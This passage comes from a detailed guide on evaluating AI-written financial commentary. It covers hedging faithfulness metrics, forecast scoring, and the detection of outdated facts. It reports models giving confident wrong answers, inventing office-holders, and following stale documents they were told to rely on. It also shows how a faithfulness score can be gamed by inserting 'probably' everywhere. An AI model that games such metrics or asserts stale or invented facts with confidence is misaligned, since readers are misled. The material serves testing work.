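| Track record | 60 of 100 similar forecasts came true | 95 of 100 did |

The forecast fails on evidence, regardless of its results on consistency and track record. A model that has learned to end every note optimistically might repeat the forecast 19 times out of 20, and so pass on consistency without any evidence for the claim. The forecast might also pass on track record if companies usually set targets they can beat.

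The standards can disagree just as sharply in real tests. Gani and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be very hard. Its reasoning steps had an average decisiveness of 0.55, while three measures of its intrinsic confidence gave 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82. The wording was a little too cautious by the consistency standard, but far too confident by track record, because only 11% of the model's final answers were right.

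Track record is the easiest standard to explain to a client. Rathi and colleagues found that 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong, with rates ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For the small Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 49%. Raters used "strong" only for wording that expressed certainty or near certainty, so even 15% is a high error rate.

Before a note goes out, the certainty of its wording should be judged against the evidence, because a reader can check that the same day. Consistency can help identify which notes a person should read, and track record shows over months whether the whole system is sound.

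### The regulator's standard

FINRA's Rule 2210, on communications with the public, offers a standard from outside AI research. It prohibits brokers from making "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" statements or claims, and requires communications to give "a sound basis for evaluating the facts". A change to the rule has been proposed, so a firm should take the exact wording from FINRA's current rulebook before building a test on it.

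"Unwarranted" is close to the evidence standard, so a claim can be unwarranted even if it turns out to be true or the model makes it consistently. "Promissory" concerns the wording itself, and "will certainly beat" reads like a promise. A judge model could apply both terms by answering two narrow questions: does the sentence promise an outcome that the source pack leaves open, and does it drop a condition that the source attached?

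The checker can also measure added certainty by scoring the source sentence and the model's sentence with the same method. If "We expect to meet our target" scores 0.75 and "Norwick will meet its target" scores 1, the model has added 0.25 of certainty. This works only when the source has a matching sentence. An inference such as "demand looks strong" has none, so a person or a judge has to decide how much certainty the facts support.

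### Comparing the wording with the model's own confidence

The consistency standard has had the most research, because a program can apply it without an answer key. The usual formula comes from the 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. For a response with *N* claims, faithfulness is

F = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

where the sum runs over the claims. A score of 1 means that every claim sounds exactly as sure as the model is.

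Take a note with three claims:

| Claim | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The average gap is 0.55 / 3, or about 0.18, so F is about 0.82. But the model stated claim B almost as a fact, even though it would make it in fewer than half of its fresh attempts. A fairly good F can hide a gap like this, so a tester should report the largest gap beside the average.

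The formula also treats overconfidence and excessive hedging alike. If claim B had a decisiveness of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.90, F would be the same, although the wording would be too hedged. To test for overconfidence, the checker should count only the gaps where decisiveness exceeds confidence, and report the opposite gaps separately.

The usual way to measure a model's confidence in a claim is to run the prompt 20 more times and compare each new answer with the original claim. Suppose 8 of 20 new notes forecast that Norwick will beat its target, 2 forecast a miss and 10 don't mention it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) count only contradictions, which would give 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer that omits the forecast as half a contradiction, which would give 0.65. Counting only agreement would give 0.40. The 2024 method was built for short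 answers with a single claim, where omissions are rare. They are common in commentary, so the tester has to choose and report a rule for counting them.

High confidence doesn't make a claim right either. A model that reads the wrong column of the release may report a 9.8% margin in all 20 notes.

### A score that "probably" can beat

A simple average of F over many responses can be high even if the model never adjusts its wording. If a model states everything as fact, its decisiveness is always 1, so its average F is just its average confidence, which is high for a model that is usually confident.

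Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort responses into ten groups by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, average F within each group, and then average the ten results. They call this conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. Every level of confidence now counts equally, and a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

Many readers take 0.5 to be the score of any wording that has nothing to do with confidence, but that is true only of extreme wording. Suppose a model uses the same phrase in every sentence, and its confidence is evenly spread within each group. If the phrase has decisiveness *d*, the average gap is (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²)/2. With the phrase values given earlier, the scores are:

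| Wording of every claim | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Highly likely" | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| "Probably" | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.51 | 0.75 |

So a program that inserted "probably" into every sentence would score 0.71 with no knowledge of what the model was sure about.

That is higher than nearly all published results. The 2024 paper tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. The models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they never hedged. When told to hedge if uncertain, they mostly scored below 0.6, and the best result was Gemini Ultra's 0.70. Even that model's wording was only weakly related to its confidence. The decisiveness scores are doubtful too, since Liu and colleagues found that the 2024 scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of short answers.

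Liu and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average cMFG was 0.36 to 0.54 without any instruction to express doubt. It was 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions, chosen separately for each model and question set. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference.

Some of the lowest scores look like artefacts. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one set, which would mean that its wording was completely certain and its answers completely inconsistent, or the reverse. Gani and colleagues point to a likelier cause, which is that the way the program fills empty groups can lower the score when a model's confidence levels don't cover all ten groups.

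MetaFaith is a method for writing better instructions. A language model drafts a system prompt that describes the model under test as highly aware of its own uncertainty, and the most effective version adds examples of hedges. On one set of questions, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75, while a prompt with the hedges but not the description of self-awareness reached 0.69. People preferred answers produced with MetaFaith to those produced with a simple instruction 83% of the time.

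This is good evidence that people like the hedged answers. But a model would also score 0.75 by calling every claim equally likely to be true or false, so cMFG alone can't show that the model hedged the right claims. Human preference can't show this either, because readers don't see how often the model would give the same answer again.

Methods for making confidence scores match accuracy don't solve this problem. Of the three that Liu and colleagues tried, adjusting the model's probabilities had mixed effects, and the other two cut cMFG from between 0.5 and 0.6 to below 0.3.

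### Hedging everything must fail the test

A model that put "may" in front of every verb would pass a test that checks only for overconfidence, but Yona and colleagues (2026) note that uniform hedging gives the reader no signal.

The control described earlier, in which Norwick has already passed its target, catches this. A third version of the release, with a target the company might or might not meet, also shows whether the wording changes with the evidence. Both versions with a target give revenue of $1.21 billion for the first nine months.

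| Full-year target in the release | What the evidence allows | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | No forecast about a target | "Norwick gave no target" |
| $1.62 billion | It needs $410 million more, about the same as last quarter | "Norwick could meet its target if sales hold up" |
| $1.2 billion | It has already passed the target | "Norwick has passed its target" |

The model should be more decisive about the target in the last row than in the middle row. "Norwick will probably meet its target" is defensible in the middle row but wrong in the last, so a model that always writes "probably" fails the last row, and one that always writes "will" fails the middle row.

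It also helps to measure the share of directly grounded claims that carry a hedge. This should be close to zero, because a figure stated in the source doesn't need wording like "Revenue may have been $412 million." Another useful measure is the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence across claims. Constant wording can't produce a positive correlation, even if its cMFG is good. Liu and colleagues measured a related correlation, between each model's average decisiveness and average confidence across tasks and prompts, and found it weak or negative for 14 of the 16 models.

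### Reasoning models, and three measures that disagree

Gani and colleagues extended the work to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They tested five open reasoning models, and two ordinary open models for comparison, on five question sets covering mathematics, science, law, expert knowledge and multi-step puzzles. They scored each step of the reasoning, in which a model may write "wait, that can't be right" several times before settling on an answer.

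The study measured confidence in three ways. The first uses the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. The second combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carries confidence forward from step to step. The third returns to a point in the reasoning, has the model continue from there ten times and counts how many continuations agree with the original step.

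The choice of measure changes the ranking. The table gives average scores for the two models that they tested on all five sets.

| Model | Token probabilities | Activations | Repeated continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.759 | 0.734 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek's model leads on two measures and QwQ on the third. Across whole responses, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated continuations. A model's wording may therefore match its confidence under one definition of confidence but not another, so a tester should use at least two.

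These scores use a revised cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. This solves the problem of empty groups but removes the fixed baseline of 0.5. If a model's confidence ran evenly from 0.6 to 1 and it used only plain statements, it would score about 0.80. The reported scores of roughly 0.64 to 0.78 are therefore hard to judge without each model's baseline.

Training a model on reasoning examples can make it sound less sure without lowering its confidence. After such training, Llama-3.1-8B hesitated and corrected itself more on science questions, and its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence, measured from its activations, rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A Qwen model showed the same pattern. MetaFaith's best prompt also did not carry over to the two main reasoning models, where the average faithfulness score barely changed, although accuracy improved.

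Clients normally see the finished note, not the reasoning behind it, so these results are indirect evidence about commentary. They still show why a tester shouldn't treat a hesitant tone as a sign of careful work.

A test might not need human readings of "likely" if it could learn how confident each model is when it uses the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, it averages the model's confidence across sentences containing that hedge, then checks how well the average predicts the model's confidence when it uses the hedge on new questions. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on other kinds.

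Most of the models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but for several, much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the study left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation across tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A broker could perhaps build a dictionary of hedges for one kind of note, but shouldn't use one built from earnings summaries to interpret forecasts.

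### Why well-calibrated confidence may still not help

The track record standard needs statements that a tester can mark true or false. The tester can then measure two properties, calibration and discrimination. A confidence signal can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about little-known people and things. They compared the confidence expressed in its hedges with the numerical confidence score it gave its own answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better.

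| Signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Stated number | 0.33 | 0.79 |

The hedges were closer to the true success rate on average, but the numbers better separated wrong answers from right ones. A broker would therefore prefer hedges for giving clients the right general impression, and numbers for choosing which doubtful claims to send to an editor.

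Better discrimination means a model loses fewer right answers when it withholds doubtful ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues described earlier, a model that gave 1,000 answers, 750 of them right, would lose 390 right ones to get its error rate down to 5%. If the 5% is a share of the answers still given, about 360 right answers and 19 wrong ones remain. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only from an AUROC of about 0.95. Yona and colleagues found no method that reached that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

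Yona and colleagues propose keeping uncertain answers and hedging them faithfully instead of withholding them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 60% confidence in each, and 60 are right. Withholding them all to avoid the 40 errors discards the 60 correct answers, while marking all 100 as uncertain lets the reader use them with care. They argue that this is also more achievable than eliminating errors. It requires information about whether the model would give a conflicting answer if asked again, rather than whether the claim is true, and that information is already inside the system.

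Hedging an invented figure does little good. In a published note, hedges are more useful for judgements such as "Demand was probably stronger in the north", which an analyst can check.

Faithful hedging does not flag errors that a model makes with full confidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, confident wording counts as faithful, and F is 1. Yona and colleagues call these errors honest mistakes and accept that only better knowledge will remove them. Wang's test on company filings showed that they are not rare in financial work, and outdated facts often belong in this group too.

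Yona and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer decisive answers, but argue that a hedge can apply to a single date or figure while the rest of the answer stays plain. Some judge models also give hedged answers lower scores, which would discourage developers from faithful hedging.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

A tester can store a forecast with a probability and score it once the outcome is known, provided it names a definite event and a date. "Norwick will do well" has neither, and "Norwick will beat its full-year target" can't be scored if the company has no target. The tester should also report the share of forecasts that can't be scored, because otherwise vague forecasts could improve a model's record.

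The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose Norwick did have a target and companies in its position beat such targets 60% of the time.

| Wording | Probability | Score if it beats | Score if it misses | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will certainly beat" | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
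| "Will probably beat" | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "About an even chance" | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Stating 60% every time gives an average score of 0.24, the best possible here for a single fixed probability. "Certainly" scores better whenever the forecast comes true, so a tester who looks only at successes will favor it. Over many forecasts, however, the occasional 0.90 for a failed forecast raises the average more than the zeros lower it.

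A useful model has to beat that 0.24, and it can only do so by telling likely successes from likely failures. Checking whether it does takes a lot of forecasts. With 100 forecasts and a true success rate of 60%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Forecasts about companies in the same quarter also tend to fail together, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 unrelated ones.

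The Brier score takes a single probability, although readers may disagree about what a phrase means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each sentence by the spread of probabilities that readers might take from it. Its score measures how far the outcome should shift that spread, with more weight when readers agree. If the average reading is 0.8 and the claim proves false, the penalty is about 0.9 when readings vary widely and 1.8 when they are fairly close. The paper calls this score faithfulness, but it compares the wording with the outcome, so it is unrelated to the F defined earlier. The experiments used language models in place of readers, so they do not show how well the spread matches that of real clients.

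Some forecasts give a range, such as "fourth-quarter revenue of $420 million to $440 million, with 90% confidence". The tester checks these by measuring *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. If only 70 of 100 ranges given with 90% confidence contain the outcome, the model is overconfident.

Coverage has the same weakness as a test that rewards hedging, since a range from zero to a billion dollars will always contain the answer. The *interval score*, where lower is better, corrects for this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. If revenue comes in at $445 million, the range above scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, while a range of $380 million to $480 million scores 100. If revenue is $430 million, the scores are 20 and 100. The narrow range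 therefore scores better when it contains the outcome or misses it by less than $4 million.

### What models' stock forecasts can justify

Research on share prices suggests how much certainty such forecasts deserve. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items about companies as good or bad for the share price. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, and counted a classification as right if the share price moved in the predicted direction between the market's opening and close on the same day.

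In the most confident fifth of cases, GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time. In the least confident fifth it was right about 51% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The signal therefore has some discrimination, but even at the top it supports "probably" at most. (The news came out during market hours, so part of each day's price movement had already happened. This test is partly about interpreting news and only partly about prediction.)

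A second experiment tested proper forecasting. The model read overnight news, and when the market opened, a simulated portfolio bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the return relative to its volatility.

| News used | Return above the risk-free rate, per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 4.24 |
| High-confidence classifications | 50% | 5.15 |
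| Low-confidence classifications | −10% | −0.39 |

The return in the last row is not statistically different from zero. The high-confidence returns would be hard to earn, because they were strongest for small, thinly traded shares, which cost more to trade. They also came mainly from bets on falling prices. The result is still useful as a test of confidence, since it shows that a broker could drop the low-confidence calls without losing anything.

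Asking the model how confident it was did not work as well. Its stated confidence ranked the news in a broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.74), but selecting news this way gave no higher return than using all of it, and a lower Sharpe ratio. When Chen and colleagues ran the same news item repeatedly, stated confidence also varied with the model's answer, averaging 0.03 higher after "positive" (option A) than after "negative" (option B).

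Models newer than GPT-4o may forecast better, but the later models in the Spanish study by Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk put only a little over half of the companies on the correct side of the index. Neither record would justify "certainly" in a note about a share price, and even "probably" would be too strong for most individual calls.

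## Finding statements that are out of date

The phrase "under chief executive Dana Holt" was true of Norwick until 31 July 2026. Measures of confidence tend to miss statements that have gone out of date, so a checker has to establish which day the phrase refers to and who ran Norwick on that day.

### How an old fact gets into a note

There are three common causes, and each needs a different repair.

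| Cause | Norwick example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory | The model learned that Holt was chief executive, and nothing in the source pack mentions the post | Add a current document |
| Old document | The pack includes last year's annual report, which names Holt | Remove the report, or state when its list of officers stopped applying |
| Ignored document | The pack names Raman, and the model writes "Holt" anyway | Change the prompt or the model, and check names after writing |

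The original note is a case of an ignored document, because the release named Raman.

To find the cause of such an error, the tester first searches the pack for "Holt". If a document contains the name, the tester removes that document and runs the prompt again. If none does, the tester asks the model who runs Norwick without giving it any documents. If the model answers "Dana Holt" several times in a row, the name probably came from memory.

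Models seem to rarely ignore a clear, current document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave six open models one sentence of current medical guidance for each of 87 questions and told them to follow it. Every model gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. Errors could well be more common in commentary, since a results release is much longer and the prompt may not ask about the chief executive at all.

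### The date check

A date check has four steps:

1. Write each claim as a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Norwick Foods, chief executive, Dana Holt".
2. Give the claim an as-of date. For a statement in the present tense this is normally the date of the note, but words such as "in June" set a different one.
3. Look up the subject and attribute in a record that stores when each value began and ended.
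4. Label the claim *current* if the value applied on the as-of date, *formerly true* if it had already ended, and *never true* if the record doesn't contain it.

Suppose the record lists these chief executives of Norwick:

| Name | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Oyelaran | 1 May 2012 | 28 February 2019 |
| Dana Holt | 1 March 2019 | 31 July 2026 |
| Priya Raman | 1 August 2026 | No end date |

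The check would then label phrases in a note dated 28 October 2026 as follows:

| Phrase | As-of date | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Under chief executive Dana Holt" | 28 October 2026 | Formerly true, until 31 July |
| "Chief executive Priya Raman" | 28 October 2026 | Current |
| "Dana Holt, chief executive in June" | June 2026 | Current on that date |
| "Chief executive Paul Stern" | 28 October 2026 | Never true |

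The second step is the hardest to automate. "Under Dana Holt, revenue rose 6.2% in the third quarter" covers three months, but Holt ran the company for only the first. No single as-of date is right for that sentence, so the checker should pass it to a person. Announced changes cause a similar problem. If Norwick announced Raman's appointment in June, a July note that calls Raman chief executive before the job has changed hands is premature, and none of the three labels fits it.

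"Never true" means only that the checker found no such value in the record. The record may be incomplete, or the checker may have failed to match "D. Holt" with "Dana Holt". Elbadry and colleagues try an exact match first, then looser ones such as a surname alone, and treat an ambiguous match as no match. If the record has no entry for a company, the checker should abstain.

Many databases keep only the latest value, so they can show that Holt is the wrong name but not whether Holt is a former chief executive or an invented one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a better design, which gives an outdated entry an end date and a link to its replacement instead of deleting it.

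### Two figures that are both right

A published statistic can change long after the period it describes. Statistical offices publish an early estimate of economic growth and revise it as more data comes in. If the first estimate for a quarter is 2.1% and a later one is 2.6%, then 2.1% is the correct figure for a note written between the two. Economists call each published version a *vintage*.

Companies also restate their accounts. Suppose that in February 2027 Norwick corrects its revenue for the third quarter of 2025:

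| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Latest published figure from | Until | Growth to $412 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $388 million | 29 October 2025 | 11 February 2027 | 6.2% |
| $384 million | 12 February 2027 | No end date | 7.3% |

The record now needs both the period that a figure describes and the time during which it was the latest published version. Database designers call such a record *bi-temporal*. With both dates, a checker can identify "revenue rose 6.2%" as correct in October 2026 but out of date by March 2027. A checker that has only the period must mark either the original figure or its revision as an error.

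Mixing vintages (editions of the same data) is an error even when each figure was once right. "Revenue rose 6.2% from $384 million" combines the old growth rate with the new base, and no edition of Norwick's accounts supports it. Models may be prone to this. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a working paper from Russia's central bank, cites a finding by Crane, Karra and Soto that models asked to recall US economic growth return a mixture of vintages. In their own experiments, Eliseev and Seleznev supplied the first published figures for growth and inflation because a forecaster would have had those at the time.

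The tester has to decide which vintage of the data a note should use. A client reading about the economy today normally wants the latest figures, but a test of what investors could have known in 2025 must use the figures available then.

### Predicting which remembered facts have changed

For a note with a few names, the simplest policy is to look up all of them. A firm with thousands of old notes or chatbot answers may have to choose which to check. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model's activations could guide that choice.

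The researchers took the dated histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something, such as a company. They turned these into 3,511 questions, each about one fact in one year between 2010 and 2026. They left out years in which the answer changed, so every question had a single right answer.

A fact had *drifted* for a given model if its value at the model's cutoff differed from its value in April 2026. Combining whether the fact had drifted with the model's answer gave five categories. The examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff was September 2022.

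| Category | Drifted? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Right | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A holder from before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (in fact Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder from before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (in fact Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (in fact Shapiro) |
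| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the record | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (in fact Jelavić) |

If a model with a March 2026 cutoff answered "Holt", the answer would count as obsolete-current. "Martin Oyelaran" would count as stale recall, and "Paul Stern" as a confabulation.

The six models gave 2,989 wrong answers in the three categories for drifted facts, and 72% of these were confabulations. The models were therefore more likely to give a name that had never been correct than to repeat an outdated one. The share of confabulations was 73% for the smaller of two Gemma models from Google and 52% for the larger, so size may matter. A date check that looks only for former office-holders would miss most of the wrong answers, so it also needs the "never true" label.

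#### What the probe detects

Confidence-based methods were little better than chance at detecting facts that had changed (AUROC 0.49 to 0.56). A common uncertainty threshold missed 55% of outdated answers, and the model's confidence in 31% of them was higher than in its typical correct answer.

Elbadry and colleagues trained a detector on changed facts, using a probe that reads the activations at the start of the answer. With all years included, its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98, but it could have relied on the year in the question, because questions about recent years usually concern changed facts. The researchers therefore used only years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the AUROC to 0.80 to 0.93.

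The probe might also have learned which kinds of fact change often, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. To test this, the researchers built a rival that uses only a fact's history. If a fact changed ρ times a year before the cutoff, and *t* years have passed since, the rival's score is

1 − e^(−ρ*t*)

This is the probability of at least one change if changes occur at a constant average rate. On facts that had changed before, the competing method reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than any confidence-based method, and the probe reached 0.91.

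In another test, pairs of models with different cutoffs were asked the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of cases for every pair. This supports the idea that the signal depends on what each model knows, but it isn't conclusive. Each model had its own probe, trained on its own set of drifted facts, and that alone could explain the difference in scores.

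#### Checking a fifth of the answers

The researchers then simulated a limited budget. Each method chose 20% of the questions for checking against the dated record.

| How the method chose the questions | Stale facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement in meaning between repeated answers | 24% |
| Uncertainty about the answer's first token | 45% |
| How often the fact had changed before | 49% |
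| Probe | 63% |

The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the percentages. The paper's accuracy figures for this simulation imply that the models got about 65% of the questions right unaided, but on the full dataset no model got more than 23% right, so the simulation must have used an easier selection of questions.

For most brokers, the 49% is the more useful result, because anyone with a dated record can calculate how often a fact has changed without access to a model's activations. A central bank that changes its interest rate four times a year scores 0.90 seven months after the cutoff, so its rate should be near the top of the list. Norwick changed chief executive once in the 14 years before March 2026, so it scores only 0.04, and a broker on a tight budget would have skipped the check that catches Dana Holt. Past changes are a reasonable guide to which facts to check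 first, but important names are worth looking up whatever their score.

The evidence for the probe comes from six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The four main kinds of fact are also narrow, and the probe was weaker on ownership (0.81) than on heads of government (0.93). In an extension to 18 kinds, the probe averaged 0.82 on a kind it had not seen in training. Its score fell to 0.78 for the quarter of facts that appear least often with dates in a large public collection of training text. Facts about a small company like Norwick would probably fall in that quarter. The models answered short questions without documents, so the results don't show how the probe would work on a market note written from a source pack.

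### When an outdated document overrides a right answer

The usual way to correct a model's outdated knowledge is to give it documents, but this fails if the documents are outdated too. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or online platform policy. In one, the US Supreme Court overturned a 40-year-old rule that courts should defer to federal agencies. Each case has a question, a current answer and an answer that used to be right.

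The model first answers each question without any document. If it answers correctly, the researchers ask again, adding a short statement of the old guidance and its year. They call the case *poisoned* if the model no longer gives the current answer. Questions the model got wrong the first time are excluded, to isolate the harm done by the document.

On medical questions, the result depended heavily on the instructions:

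| Model | Old document, no instruction | Old document, told to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 66% |

For four open models told to follow the document, the rates were 66% to 91% in medicine, 41% to 54% for platform policies, 20% to 62% in law and 17% to 35% for software. The two largest, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, had the highest rates in medicine. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of the 83 medical answers it had right, but only 12 of the 46 in law. None of the cases is about finance.

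The higher rates, from tests in which the model is told to follow the document, are closer to a broker's situation. A broker usually tells the model to rely on the release, which is a standard defence against fabricated figures but makes the model more likely to accept outdated statements. The lower rates may be a fairer measure of how well the model judges evidence, since a model told to follow a document has been instructed to accept what it says.

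The test also covers only questions that the model could answer unaided. A model with a training cutoff before August 2026 has not learned that Raman runs Norwick, so it has no correct answer to abandon. If the pack contains only last year's annual report, the model will presumably write "Holt", and better judgement could not supply Raman's name.

#### Dates help less than end dates

Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases in which official sources showed when the old guidance stopped applying. They kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The old answer was right on the earlier date and wrong on the later one.

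The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the models gave the old answer on the later date. A model that always switched correctly would score 100.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

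The poor results in the first column are partly due to missing information, because a document's date shows its age but not whether its contents still apply. The other columns show that large models can use this information when they are given it. For Norwick, the pack should therefore include "The officers listed in this report held their posts until 31 July 2026", and not just "Annual report, 2025". Someone still has to know the end date, and the dated record can also be used to look it up.

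Asking the model whether a document is outdated worked less well. Llama-3.1-8B classified all 87 old medical statements as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Its answers to a separate prompt still followed the old guidance in most cases. The finished text therefore needs checking even when the model has flagged its sources as outdated.

The researchers also tried to keep old documents from reaching the model. Their search tool ranked documents half by relevance and half by recency, with a small bonus for wording that announces a replacement. With correct dates, this reduced poisoning for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law by only 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, to rates of 53% to 61%. Without dates the tool made little difference, and with wrong dates it never put the current document first. A broker who relies on upload dates could easily have wrong dates, because someone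 may upload an old filing today.

### Test documents without telltale labels

A test of whether a model notices outdated documents is easy to spoil. If an old release is labelled "superseded" or refers to "former chief executive Dana Holt", the model can pass by relying on a clue that real files seldom contain.

Yadav therefore proposes that the old and new versions of a test document should differ only in the value that changed. For Norwick, the pair might be:

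- **Old:** "Norwick Foods, led by chief executive Dana Holt, sells packaged food in nine countries."
- **New:** "Norwick Foods, led by chief executive Priya Raman, sells packaged food in nine countries."

Yadav removed the label "[OUTDATED]" from an earlier test. According to the paper's main text, this cut the accuracy of the comparison systems by up to 14 percentage points, but an appendix lists a fall of 14 points for one and 18 for another. Yadav's own system lost 4 points, so the label had inflated its score too, though by less.

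Even after the labels are removed, other clues can show which value is newer. When Yadav required a standard search-based system to answer, it gave the old value 35% to 40% of the time in three of the four tests, but only 15% of the time for software versions. A higher version number is usually newer, so the model could guess. Revenue figures have the same problem, because most companies grow. If the newer figure were always larger, the test would reward a model for choosing the larger number, so the newer figure should be smaller in about half of the pairs.

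In Yadav's tests, only the order in which the documents arrive shows which value is current. That is fair for a storage system, which can track the order, but a model given both sentences about Norwick without dates has no basis for choosing between them and should report the conflict. To test whether the model uses dates, the tester can add a date line in the same format to each document, then make a second pair with the dates swapped. Holt is the right answer in the second pair, so a model that always gives the same name, or always takes its answer from the first document, will fail one of the two.

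Yadav's own remedy is a rule for storing facts. When a new statement has the same subject and attribute as an old one but a different value, the system ends the old entry and stops showing it to the model. In the forced-answer tests, this cut the share of old values to between 0% and 3%. Ordinary search by similarity of meaning can't distinguish a changed value from a rewording. On average, contradictory statements were slightly more similar to the original (0.81) than rewordings were (0.80), because changing one number leaves the rest of a sentence intact.

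The evidence is thin. Each of the four tests had 20 or 30 template sentences, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and Yadav works for the company behind the system. On messier text, the share of changes that the system handled fell from about 97% to 44%. The rule also treats the last document to arrive as the newest, so if someone uploaded Norwick's 2025 annual report in November 2026, the system would again treat Dana Holt as the current chief executive.

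### When the model already knows what happened next

Tests set in the past have the opposite problem. Suppose a tester gives a model a company's results from August 2008 and asks for a forecast. A model trained on later text may forecast well only because that text covered the financial crisis that followed. Researchers call this *lookahead bias* and often try to prevent it by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

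Eliseev and Seleznev devised a way to check whether that instruction works. One of their prompts gives today's date as 15 May 2005, along with the US interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). It tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and asks it to forecast the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt gives the same numbers and instruction, but with today's date as 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be about the same.

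The researchers ran this test on three open models from 2025: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used figures from 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025 and asked for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. They ran each prompt 100 times to compare the whole spread of forecasts. All three models failed on all three measures, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

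The figures for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. When given the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower numbers. When given the 2030 date, they emphasized inflation more. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events it had been told to ignore. DeepSeek usually didn't, and its explanations seemed reasonable without any hindsight. They looked suspicious only when compared with its responses for 2030, so a tester can't rule out lookahead bias by reading a model's reasoning.

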